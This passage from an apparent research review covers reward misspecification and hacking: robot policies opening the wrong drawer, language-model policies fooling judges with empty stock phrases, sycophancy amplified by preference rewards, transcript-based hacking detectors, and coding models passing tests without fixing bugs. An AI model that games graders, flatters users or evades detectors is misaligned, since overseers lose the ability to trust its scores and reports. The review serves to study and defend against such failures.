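| "Open the top drawer" | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| "Pick up the cup" | 0.012 | 0.017 |

The instruction about the cup brought every score close to zero, so Robometer did use the instruction to identify the type of task. But when the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer scored higher than those that opened the top one. RoboReward also scored the middle drawer higher, with an average of 4.91 against 4.83 for the top drawer on its five-point scale.

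Both reward models had trained on videos paired with the wrong instructions, which was supposed to prevent this. In many of those pairs, the video and the instruction probably differed in more than the object, so a model could reject them without learning to tell one drawer from another. Luo and colleagues recommend adding harder examples, in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

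### Why both outcomes grow

Successes and wrong-drawer failures could both increase because most new cases of each had previously been other kinds of failure. Luo and colleagues compared the same test situations before and after training in five Robometer runs from the second starting policy. Of the other failures, 302 had become successes and 189 had become wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes had become wrong-drawer failures, while 50 wrong-drawer failures had become successes.

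A formula for training with a KL penalty explains this pattern. Suppose the starting policy produces a particular attempt with frequency p, the trained policy produces it with frequency q, and the attempt earns reward r. If β is the weight of the penalty (written λ in the Atari section), training maximises

Σ q r − β Σ q log(q/p)

where Σ means adding up over all possible attempts. Now define another set of frequencies,

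q* = p × exp(r/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes them add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(q*/p) + β log Z. Substituting this for r turns the objective into

β log Z − β Σ q log(q/q*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The sum in the second term is the KL distance between q and q*, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when q = q*, which means that

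new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(reward/β)

Researchers call this an exponential tilt. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets it as updating a belief, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for whole sequences of states.

For the drawer, the starting shares are 17.2% success, 14.1% wrong drawer and 68.7% other. Robometer's mean scores were 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures. Its mean over all attempts was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. At 1/β = 1, the three shares become

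0.172 × exp(0.64) ≈ 0.33

0.141 × exp(0.61) ≈ 0.26

0.687 × exp(0.18) ≈ 0.82

before dividing by their total, 1.41. A larger 1/β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation.

| Outcome | Start | 1/β = 1 | 1/β = 2 | 1/β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 23% | 30% | 47% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 18% | 23% | 34% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 58% | 47% | 19% |

This calculation replaces the rewards within each outcome with their mean, which is a good approximation when optimisation is weak. As optimisation gets stronger, the result depends more on the highest-scoring attempts within each outcome, whose rewards may be far from the mean.

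Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is above the mean of all attempts, which is 0.32 here. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both have mean rewards far above that. So a reward model can give successes the highest average score and still make wrong-drawer failures more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derived the same condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) for language models that learn to agree with users' false beliefs.

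Luo and colleagues also applied the formula to each of the 512 starting attempts, without averaging within outcomes. They chose β so that the mean reward rose as much as it had in training. For Robometer, the formula gave increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-drawer failures, compared with measured increases of 10.0 and 10.2 over eight runs. It did worse for a small success classifier they trained on the simulator's labels. From the second starting policy, the formula predicted a gain of 33 points in success, but training on the classifier produced only 16. The formula only changes how often the policy does things it already does, so it can't account for the new behaviour that training also produces.

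The formula fits better when the policy can only choose among existing behaviours. In separate experiments, Luo and colleagues froze the policy and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed sequences of random noise for the policy to turn into movements. Wrong-object failures became clearly more common in 11 of 20 runs. Across 26 comparisons, the predicted and measured changes had a rank correlation of 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for successes. On the drawer task with Robometer, a simple comparison of mean rewards predicted the changes better (correlation 0.80) than the AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer failures did (0.10).

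Some selectors eventually chose mainly the noise sequences with the highest scores. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. This is the same over-optimisation that occurred in the Atari experiments. The formula predicts it when wrong-drawer failures have the highest scores and optimisation is strong.

### Three predictions about cubes

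The explanation came after the drawer results, so Luo and colleagues tested it on a new task and made their predictions before training. A simulated arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block. Nearby was a decoy cube, either blue or nearly the same red. The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy. It mostly chose a cube by its position, so when the experimenters swapped the cubes, it usually still picked from the same place.

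A decoy stack therefore takes the place of a correct stack, because the arm reaches for the first position less often when it reaches for the second more often. The relevant comparison is between the scores of decoy stacks and correct ones. With the near-red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position, whichever cube the arm had used.

| Target position and decoy | Mean score, correct stacks | Mean score, decoy stacks | Predicted increase in decoy stacks? | Decoy stacks, before → after |
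|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, near-red decoy | 0.55 | 0.67 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Second, near-red decoy | 0.73 | 0.52 | No | 18% → 0% |
| First, near-red or blue decoy | 0.67 | About 0.45 | No | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the first arrangement, training on the simulator's record of success eliminated decoy stacks, so the task was learnable and Robometer was responsible for the increase. In the other two, Robometer also eliminated decoy stacks, and success rose to 88% and 84%. The first two rows differ only in which cube was in which position. The same reward model was harmful in only one of those arrangements, so testing it on its own could not have told them apart.

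In the third arrangement, the blue decoy looked so different from the target that its stacks scored low even from the second position. The policy chose positions the same way for both decoys, so training followed the average over the two, which favoured the target.

These predictions depended on knowing what a decoy stack competes with. In the second arrangement, decoy stacks scored 0.52, below correct stacks but above the mean of 0.34 for all attempts. Comparing them with the mean, which worked for the drawer, would have wrongly predicted an increase in decoy stacks. Anyone using the method on a new task first has to find out how the policy chooses.

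### A check before training

The same reasoning gives a check that needs no training run:

1. Run the starting policy on a set of test situations.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher, on average, than the attempts they could replace. For the drawer these are all attempts, and for the cubes they are the correct stacks.

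The check takes between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator or a person watching the videos can supply the labels. On videos of the starting policy on the real robot, Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures a mean score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 over all attempts, so the check would have flagged the problem there too.

The check gave the right answer in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues trained the full policy. They made seven of the predictions before training and two afterwards. The nine studies used only three starting policies, so they provide less evidence than nine separate tests would.

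If the check flags a reward, stopping training early is a poor remedy. In the runs from the second starting policy, successes and wrong-drawer failures had both increased after ten rounds of training, and both were higher at every later measurement. Stopping sooner would have prevented some wrong-drawer failures but also lost some successes. The Robometer policies had also moved about as far from the starting policy as those trained on the completion signal, so the distance did not cause the problem.

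Another idea is to score each video under both instructions and subtract the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer". This made the ranking worse, because naming the top drawer raised the scores of attempts that had opened the middle one.

### Putting the other drawer back

The remedy that worked changes the images before Robometer scores them. After each attempt, the software uses the simulator's record to render the eight images again, with every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position. The robot and the middle drawer stay where they were in the original images. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show its arm beside a cabinet on which nothing has moved. This method requires no labels and no retraining of the reward model.

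The mean score for wrong-drawer failures among the starting policy's attempts fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean for successes hardly changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. The mean over all attempts was now 0.27, so the reward passed the check. Training on it raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as training on the completion signal. In the cube arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the new policies succeeded about as often as the original Robometer policies but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the originals.

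In one control experiment, the software rendered the images again without moving anything back. Wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. A second control used a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. This failed on the drawer task because the robot had nudged another drawer that far in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes. After training with this rule, successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512.

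Resetting the other objects removes the reward for moving them but adds no penalty. An arm that opens the middle drawer and knocks a glass off the cabinet would get full reward, because the glass is back in place in the images. The method would also withhold reward for useful steps if the instruction left out an object the robot has to move. For example, an instruction to take a mug from a cupboard may not mention the door. Listing the objects that matter might fix either problem, but somebody would have to write that list for each task.

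The remedy also needs a simulator that can restore and edit the scene. Luo and colleagues trained their policies in simulation and used the real robot only for testing. A robot that learns entirely from real practice has no simulated scene to restore and edit, though people could still run the check by labelling videos.

The evidence covers two tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward. The upper drawer stood partly open at the start, which may have made the mistake unusually easy. The experiments don't show how often this happens in other scenes.

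The check also covers only failures that somebody has thought to label. Suppose that in 5 of the 352 other failures, the robot had tipped the whole cabinet forward so that a drawer slid out, and Robometer had scored those attempts at 0.9. They would raise the mean score for other failures by only about 0.01, and the check would pass. Training could still make tipping more common, because each of those attempts scores far above the average. Reviewing the highest-scoring failures by hand might reveal the tipping, but only if the starting policy had already tipped the cabinet at least once.

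## Learned judges and demonstration-based rewards for language models

In the drawer experiment, the simulator recorded where every drawer ended up, so Luo and colleagues could tell when the robot had opened the wrong one. No such record exists when a language model writes a proof, a poem or medical advice, and checking a single answer can take an expert an hour. Developers therefore often use learned rewards for text. In one approach, a second language model judges whether each answer is correct. In another, the reward comes from answers experts have written.

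A language model policy writes the text that the judge reads, so if the judge overrates some kind of text, the policy can produce it. A robot is more constrained because it can raise its score only by changing what the camera sees, and its arm can make only certain changes. The language model policy and its judge have also often learned from similar data, so the judge may miss the same mistakes that the policy makes.

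### Grading against a reference answer

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained an early judge for grade-school arithmetic in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). A common setup today makes the judge's task easier by giving it the correct answer along with the question and the policy's response. The judge outputs YES if the response matches the correct answer and NO if it doesn't, and the policy gets a reward of 1 for a YES and 0 for a NO. A simple program could compare two numbers, but a language model can also recognise the same answer in different words.

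Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a training run of this kind that collapsed. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the judge was a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), while its KL distance from the starting policy rose sharply. When tested on 5,000 new questions, the trained policy answered 94% of them with a single stock phrase that announces a line of reasoning, and nothing else. Almost all the other responses were similar phrases. The judge accepted about 90% of these empty responses.

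The exploit increases reward whenever the judge accepts an empty response more often than the policy can answer correctly. If the policy gets 40% of the questions right and the judge grades its real attempts accurately, trying to answer gives an average reward of 0.4, while the stock phrase gives 0.9. Training on hard questions is therefore the most risky. The phrase was probably easy to find because language models often begin their answers that way and the policy only had to stop sooner. Training included a KL penalty, but its weight of 0.01 was too small to prevent the collapse.

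### Accurate judges that accept empty answers

Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges on ten empty responses, which were punctuation marks, a blank space and stock openings in several languages. They paired each response with questions from five benchmarks, three of them in mathematics. The judges' instructions were to output NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete. The table shows how often some of the judges output YES, along with their accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test of such judges that has human-checked labels.

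| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst response and benchmark | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
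| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |

General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are models that other researchers had trained specifically to grade answers. Newer judges than these may do better.

VerifyBench accuracy, in the last column, hardly predicts the results in the other columns. The large Qwen model and Multi-sub RM are about equally accurate on VerifyBench, but the Qwen model accepts two-thirds of the empty responses and Multi-sub RM accepts about 1%. VerifyBench tests judges on ordinary attempts at an answer, and a policy in training can stop making such attempts.

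A low average can also hide a serious weakness. On 933 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted one of the empty responses 56% of the time. With this judge, a policy that could solve half the problems would earn more by giving that empty response every time.

### Judges that solve the question themselves

Larger judges were not consistently safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model accepted the fewest empty responses, but it agreed with people about real answers only slightly more often than chance. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models offered the best balance, and the error rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

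Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution, largely ignoring the policy's response. They tested this by removing the question from the judge's input. On the three mathematics benchmarks, the share of empty responses that the 72-billion-parameter judge accepted fell from between 54% and 88% to under 3%. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62% to 50%. Judges often need the question there to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, so the researchers recommend removing it only for mathematics.

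They also asked judges to reason step by step and took the majority verdict of five attempts. This lowered the large Qwen model's average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. One model can make the same mistake in all five attempts, just as the members of an ensemble can all make the same mistake.

### Training a judge on unfinished answers

To build a more robust judge, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 graded responses from earlier work. They then had GPT-4o mini solve 20,000 of the questions step by step, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it NO. These sentences typically only restate the task. None of them matched any of the ten test responses.

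A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on all 180,000 examples accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and 2.9% in the worst case. Its accuracy on VerifyBench was 94.5%, so it did not achieve these low rates by rejecting everything.

The unfinished answers explain only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM, trained from the same Qwen model on the same 160,000 responses but without the unfinished answers, had already reduced the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding them mainly helped with the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. The labels on the 160,000 responses came from the same 72-billion-parameter model that the collapsed policy had fooled. That model grades ordinary responses well, so its labels could be used to train a smaller judge that was more robust than the model itself.

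The new judge also rejected phrases it had not seen in training, which a list of banned phrases could not do. Such a list would be easy to get around. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to the known ones and found more that fooled GPT-4o. On one benchmark of arithmetic problems, GPT-4o accepted six of the new phrases 26% of the time on average.

But Zhao and colleagues tested the retrained judge only on fixed responses and did not train a policy against it. A policy might find a different kind of exploit, such as ending a wrong answer with a confident claim to have checked the work. They mention phrases about checking and reconsidering as a subject for future research.

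### Rewards from expert answers

A judge with a reference answer is of little use for a poem or an essay, where many different answers are good. But there are often collections of good answers to such tasks written by experts. The usual way to use these is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model to make the expert's answer more probable. This is behavioural cloning for text, and small mistakes can build up in the same way. Expert answers also tend to leave out the reasoning that led to them, so fine-tuning on them doesn't teach the model how to reason.

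*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) instead uses a version of the adversarial loop. The policy reasons privately and then gives an answer, and it earns reward when a critic attributes that answer to the expert. Sun and van der Schaar had earlier trained a classifier on expert answers and used it to choose the best of several responses, but they had not explored training the policy and the classifier together.

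In its simplest form, the critic reads one answer at a time and labels it as the expert's or the policy's. This became unstable as the policy improved, because the critic was then close to guessing and the rewards were mostly noise. Cai and colleagues' full method, called RARO, shows the critic two answers to the same question, one from the expert and one from the policy, without saying which is which. The critic picks the one it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie. On mathematics tasks, the rewards are as follows:

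| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

Training repeats five steps:

1. Take a batch of questions with expert answers.
2. Have the policy write 16 answers to each question.
3. Have the critic compare each of these with the expert's answer, reasoning in writing before it gives a verdict, and reward the policy accordingly.
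4. Train the critic on pairs of answers, half of them new and half from a store of all the policy's past answers.
5. Update the policy and the critic together, with a small KL penalty.

One language model plays both parts, with different instructions for each.

### How the critic keeps up

The tie option limits how much the policy can gain by fooling the critic. A critic with less than a 55% chance of being right earns more by declaring a tie, so a well-trained critic chooses an answer only when it is right at least 55% of the time. The policy wins at most 45% of those comparisons, so its average reward from them is at most 0.45. An answer that the critic can't distinguish from the expert's earns 0.6. The policy can gain from a misleading answer only until the critic learns to recognise it.

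The store of past answers prevents the critic from forgetting what it has learned. When Cai and colleagues removed the store, the policy cycled through a few kinds of answer that each fooled the critic for a while. After about 300 steps, the critic's reward swung wildly, and eventually the critic declared a tie every time, which left the policy with nothing to learn from. On mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 41.3% accuracy with the store and 35.4% without it. A critic that gave verdicts without reasoning first also ended up declaring only ties, and accuracy was 35.9%.

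At this scale, using one model as both policy and critic did no visible harm, despite the concern that the critic would have the same blind spots as the policy. A version with two separate models reached 39.4%, slightly below the shared model and within the margin of error.

### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

Cai and colleagues tried three tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, and the expert answers came from GPT-5. For DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 varied mathematics problems, they used only the final answers. For poetry, GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each of about 40,000 published poems, and the poem served as the expert's answer.

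| Task and model size | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | Reward from true correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems judged better than the expert's, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

On DeepMath, fine-tuning made the larger model slightly worse, while RARO recovered more than half of the gain from the true reward. The best other method that needed no correctness checker reached 49.3%.

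RARO's advantage depends on giving the model enough tokens to reason. On Countdown, the fine-tuned model scored 40.7% regardless of its token limit, while the RARO model scored 33.1% with 256 tokens and 61.3% with 4,096. The RARO model had learned to try a combination, check whether the result was too high or too low, and try another, although none of the expert answers demonstrated this kind of search.

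The critic is also useful after training. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose to 68.4%. The critic could still tell better answers from worse ones, unlike the finished GAIL discriminator, which gave the same score to everything that the policy and the demonstrator both did. Training with the critic is slower than with a true reward because each step takes 15% to 32% longer and the method needs more steps.

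For each method, Cai and colleagues kept the version of the model that scored best on a validation set. On the mathematics tasks, this requires known answers, so developers without a way to check correctness would need another way to decide when to stop training.

The poetry result is harder to interpret. GPT-5 both wrote the prompts and judged the poems, so the 25% may partly reflect GPT-5's taste. Both the critic's and the policy's rewards swung up and down during training on this task. Cai and colleagues don't know how much of this came from instability and how much from prompts having several equally good poems.

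### When people reward agreement

Human preferences can also reward the wrong behaviour, as they did when the robot hand moved in front of the camera. Shapira and colleagues call an answer sycophantic when it agrees with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. For example, if someone asks a language model why experts lie about climate change, an answer that accepts the false premise is sycophantic. If the people who compare answers tend to favour agreement, the reward model learns to favour it too, and a policy trained with that model becomes more sycophantic.

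The drawer section gave their condition for weak optimisation, which is that agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues also derive the exact change under the exponential tilt:

change in the share of agreeing answers = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the false belief. The average of exp(reward/β) is m₁ over those answers, m₀ over the rest and Z over all answers.

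Suppose every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, every correction earns 0.5, and 1/β = 1. A model that agrees 30% of the time before training will agree 41% of the time afterward, while one that starts at 1% will rise to only 1.6%. The same biased reward therefore does much less damage to a model that already rarely agrees with false beliefs.

Stronger optimisation can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose that corrections always earn a reward of 1, while 19 in 20 agreeing answers earn 0 and the remaining 1 in 20, which are especially flattering, earn 5. Agreeing answers then earn less on average (0.25) than corrections. If the model starts out agreeing 30% of the time, the formula gives 29% at 1/β = 0.5 but 57% at 1/β = 1. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers has a similar effect. The chosen answer is sycophantic about 21% of the time with 16 candidates and about 62%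 with 64, because a larger set is more likely to include a flattering answer. This reward would have looked safe in a test that used only weak optimisation.

Shapira and colleagues trace the bias towards agreement to the comparisons, and find that optimisation amplifies it. They identify a form of labeller bias that predicts when the reward will favour agreement. In experiments with several models and datasets, they found that the reward often did so, and that the difference in reward predicted which way the model's behaviour would shift. A program that checks correctness could be fixed if it gave higher rewards to false answers, but as with the robot hand, more comparisons from the same people would not remove the bias.

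Their remedy subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward. They calculate the penalty to keep training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained policy as little as possible, measured by KL distance. Any sycophancy the model had before training can remain.

### Detecting exploits in transcripts

When nobody can measure true success, one option is to read what the model did and look for signs of exploitation. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven public datasets into a benchmark of 92,761 entries for this purpose. The exploits range from padding an answer with words that a grader counts to rewriting the program that computes the reward.

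Six language models were asked to estimate the probability that a transcript showed reward hacking. The test used 5,021 transcripts from six of the datasets. It didn't include sycophancy, which appears in the benchmark only as multiple-choice questions. The table covers the five detectors that completed the test and lists two datasets separately, MALT and TRACE, which contain long records of models using software tools.

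| Detector | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE | Accuracy on the other four datasets | Clean transcripts flagged, all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 82.5% | 95.9% | 2.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 80.2% | 96.1% | 3.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.2% | 91.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.2% | 88.3% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 83.0% | 73.6% | 35.3% |

The best detector had an overall AUROC of 0.962, but the four strongest were 11 to 16 points less accurate on the two datasets of tool-use records and caught a much smaller share of the exploits there. Quan and colleagues caution that tool use may not be the cause, because these datasets also differ from the others in several ways, including length, the kinds of exploit and how people checked the labels.

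Rare exploits cause the same problem for a detector as rare successes do for a success classifier. If only 1% of transcripts contain an exploit, most of the transcripts a detector flags will be clean, even if its false-positive rate is only 2.2%.

Training a detector on known exploits helped unevenly, and a high score on familiar exploits was a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones. Quan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on five of the six datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The AUROC rose on five of them, in one case from 0.745 to 0.984, but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on the other. Training on multiple-choice examples raised the AUROC on similar questions to 0.999, but on open-ended transcripts it was 0.492, no better than guessing.

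Comparing transcripts from different stages of training provides evidence that a single transcript can't. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a detector for training in which a judge scores answers against a rubric, or list of criteria. The detector is a language model with software tools that has access to the prompts, answers, scores and rubrics, but not to any measure of true quality. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut that the policy may have learned, and measures how common that shortcut has become. It then narrows down when the shortcut appeared and inspects high-scoring answers. If the evidence doesn't support any proposed shortcut, it raises no alarm. The collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw should be easy to detect this way, because the answers became very short while the judge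 kept accepting them.

Quan and colleagues leave for future work any tests against policies that try to evade detection. Such tests matter most if developers subtract the detector's score from the reward, because the policy would then be training against the detector as well, and any exploit the detector missed would keep its full reward.

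## Writing the goal down directly

Zhao and colleagues' judge gave full reward for a stock phrase with no answer after it. A short program that compared the final number with the answer key would have given no reward. Writing the goal as a rule therefore seems safer where the task allows, but learners also exploit written rules, including rules that run exactly as programmed.

### The boat that stayed in the lagoon

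OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a learner that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, with the game's own score as its reward. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a player with a high score would also have raced well.

The learner found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It drove the boat in circles and timed each lap to hit them as they came back. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

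The score counted every target correctly, but it didn't require the boat to finish the race, which people who play a racing game usually want to do anyway.

A bonus for finishing is hard to set because the amount needed depends on how long the game runs. Suppose a full race takes 100 seconds and earns 400 points, while circling earns 30 points every 6 seconds, or 500 in the same time. A finishing bonus of 150 makes the race worth 550, more than circling. But if the game runs for 200 seconds, circling earns 1,000, and the boat goes back to circling in the lagoon.

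In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) treat the targets as a badly designed shaping reward, which is a reward for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged if they have the potential form described in the section on taxi drivers. For example, a reward of 1 for every metre forwards and −1 for every metre backwards adds up to zero over any closed loop, so circling would earn nothing.

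OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations as one remedy, because most people would try to finish the course. It also warned that a neural network supplying the reward could give high scores to situations that match no sensible goal.

### The upturned brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Their simplest reward was 1 when the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise. This reward matched the goal, but an untrained arm almost never stacks two bricks by chance, so they added smaller rewards for reaching the brick and lifting it.

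In one version, the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. Popov and colleagues say only that the rule measured from the wrong point on the brick. According to Krakovna and colleagues, it measured the height of the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down. They say the rule failed to require that the brick's top face be above its bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the other brick.

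Popov and colleagues made other mistakes with the same task. One reward led the arm to grip the brick in a way that made stacking impractical. With another, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go ended the reward for lifting before the reward for stacking began.

### When a better learner does worse

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied how the harm from a flawed reward depends on the learner. The researchers used simulations of road traffic, COVID-19 restrictions and insulin treatment, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they wrote a true reward and one or more flawed proxies, with nine proxies in all. They then trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and scored them on the true reward.

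In one traffic simulation, a neural network controlled cars joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged them.

A made-up example shows why this earned more reward. If one car merges with 19 others and all 20 then drive at 24 metres per second, the average speed is 24. If that car stops instead and the other 19 drive at 30, the average is 28.5. The stopped car lowers the average speed by the same amount however long it waits, even though its journey time keeps growing.

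Larger networks ended up with a lower true reward on five of the nine proxies, and on four of these the drop came suddenly at a certain size. The kind of flaw seemed to matter. The drop occurred with three of the four proxies that measured the wrong quantity, but with only one of the four that weighted the right quantities wrongly. The ninth proxy, which measured speed on only part of the road, also caused a drop.

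Larger networks did not always do worse. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the player for surviving without shooting. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints, which also raised their true score.

Checking whether the proxy correlated with the true reward would have caught few of these failures. In most cases, the two were positively correlated on the behaviour that Pan and colleagues sampled, even after training had lowered the true reward. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted network, but each detector did little better than chance on at least one task.

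These were small networks trained on single simulations, so the sizes at which their behaviour changed are a poor guide to current systems. The comparison still matters for written rules, because a rule that has worked for years with weak learners may fail with a stronger one.

### Exact checks in mathematics

Developers now train language models with rewards from programmed checks, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For mathematics, the check usually extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference. The rest of the response doesn't affect the reward, so a confident tone or a stock opening can't raise it.

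*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared a rule with a language-model judge on 500 mathematics problems:

| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 52 | 0 |
| Language-model judge | 81 | 168 |

The rule's mistakes came from formatting. In one case, it rejected 0.028672 because the reference answer was written as the equivalent fraction, 448/15625. Rules do worse when answers can take many forms. On a more varied set of questions, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that three rule-based checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of the correct answers, although at least 98% of the answers they accepted were right. The paper also tested checkers that combined rules with a language model, and found reward hacking in some of the training runs that used them.

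Rejecting correct answers also hurts training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, fixing these errors raised the model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

An exact rule can also contain a bug. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more, which is what a tolerance of one part in 10,000 would produce. Once someone notices such a bug, fixing it takes one line of code.

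Formal proofs allow the strictest check. Lean, a program that verifies proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows. But it checks only the formal statement it receives, which may not match the problem that people had in mind. If someone translating the problem into a formal statement accidentally assumes that some number is both even and odd, anything follows, so a valid proof of the statement doesn't solve the original problem. An audit of five benchmarks in Gupta and Joshi's review found statements that were true for empty reasons like this, and others that nobody could prove.

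### Tests that grade programs

A program can be written correctly in many ways, so developers check it by running it on chosen inputs and looking at the outputs. These tests can accept incorrect programs and reject correct ones. The clearest measurements of these errors come from evaluations, which don't use the results to train the model.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software bugs that engineers had already screened for bad tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 of these problems that the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description in 59.4% of the cases. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description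 never mentioned, and the other 5.1% had various faults.

One set of tests called a function named get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If all the other problems were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty.

A model can pass tests like these by reproducing the original repair from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and for one of them it cited the release notes of the software it was repairing in its written reasoning. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

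Tests can also accept wrong repairs. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) gave language models 49 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and asked them to write repairs that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing repair and the original repair on further inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a passing repair that behaved differently from the original on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. One of these repairs worked only for the exact file names in the test.

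Different behaviour isn't always wrong, since a bug often has several good fixes. On inputs that the bug report describes, the older model's repairs differed on 8.2% of the tasks and the newer model's on 21.8%. The tests were identical for both models, so the rate of bad tests depends on which model is trying to pass them.

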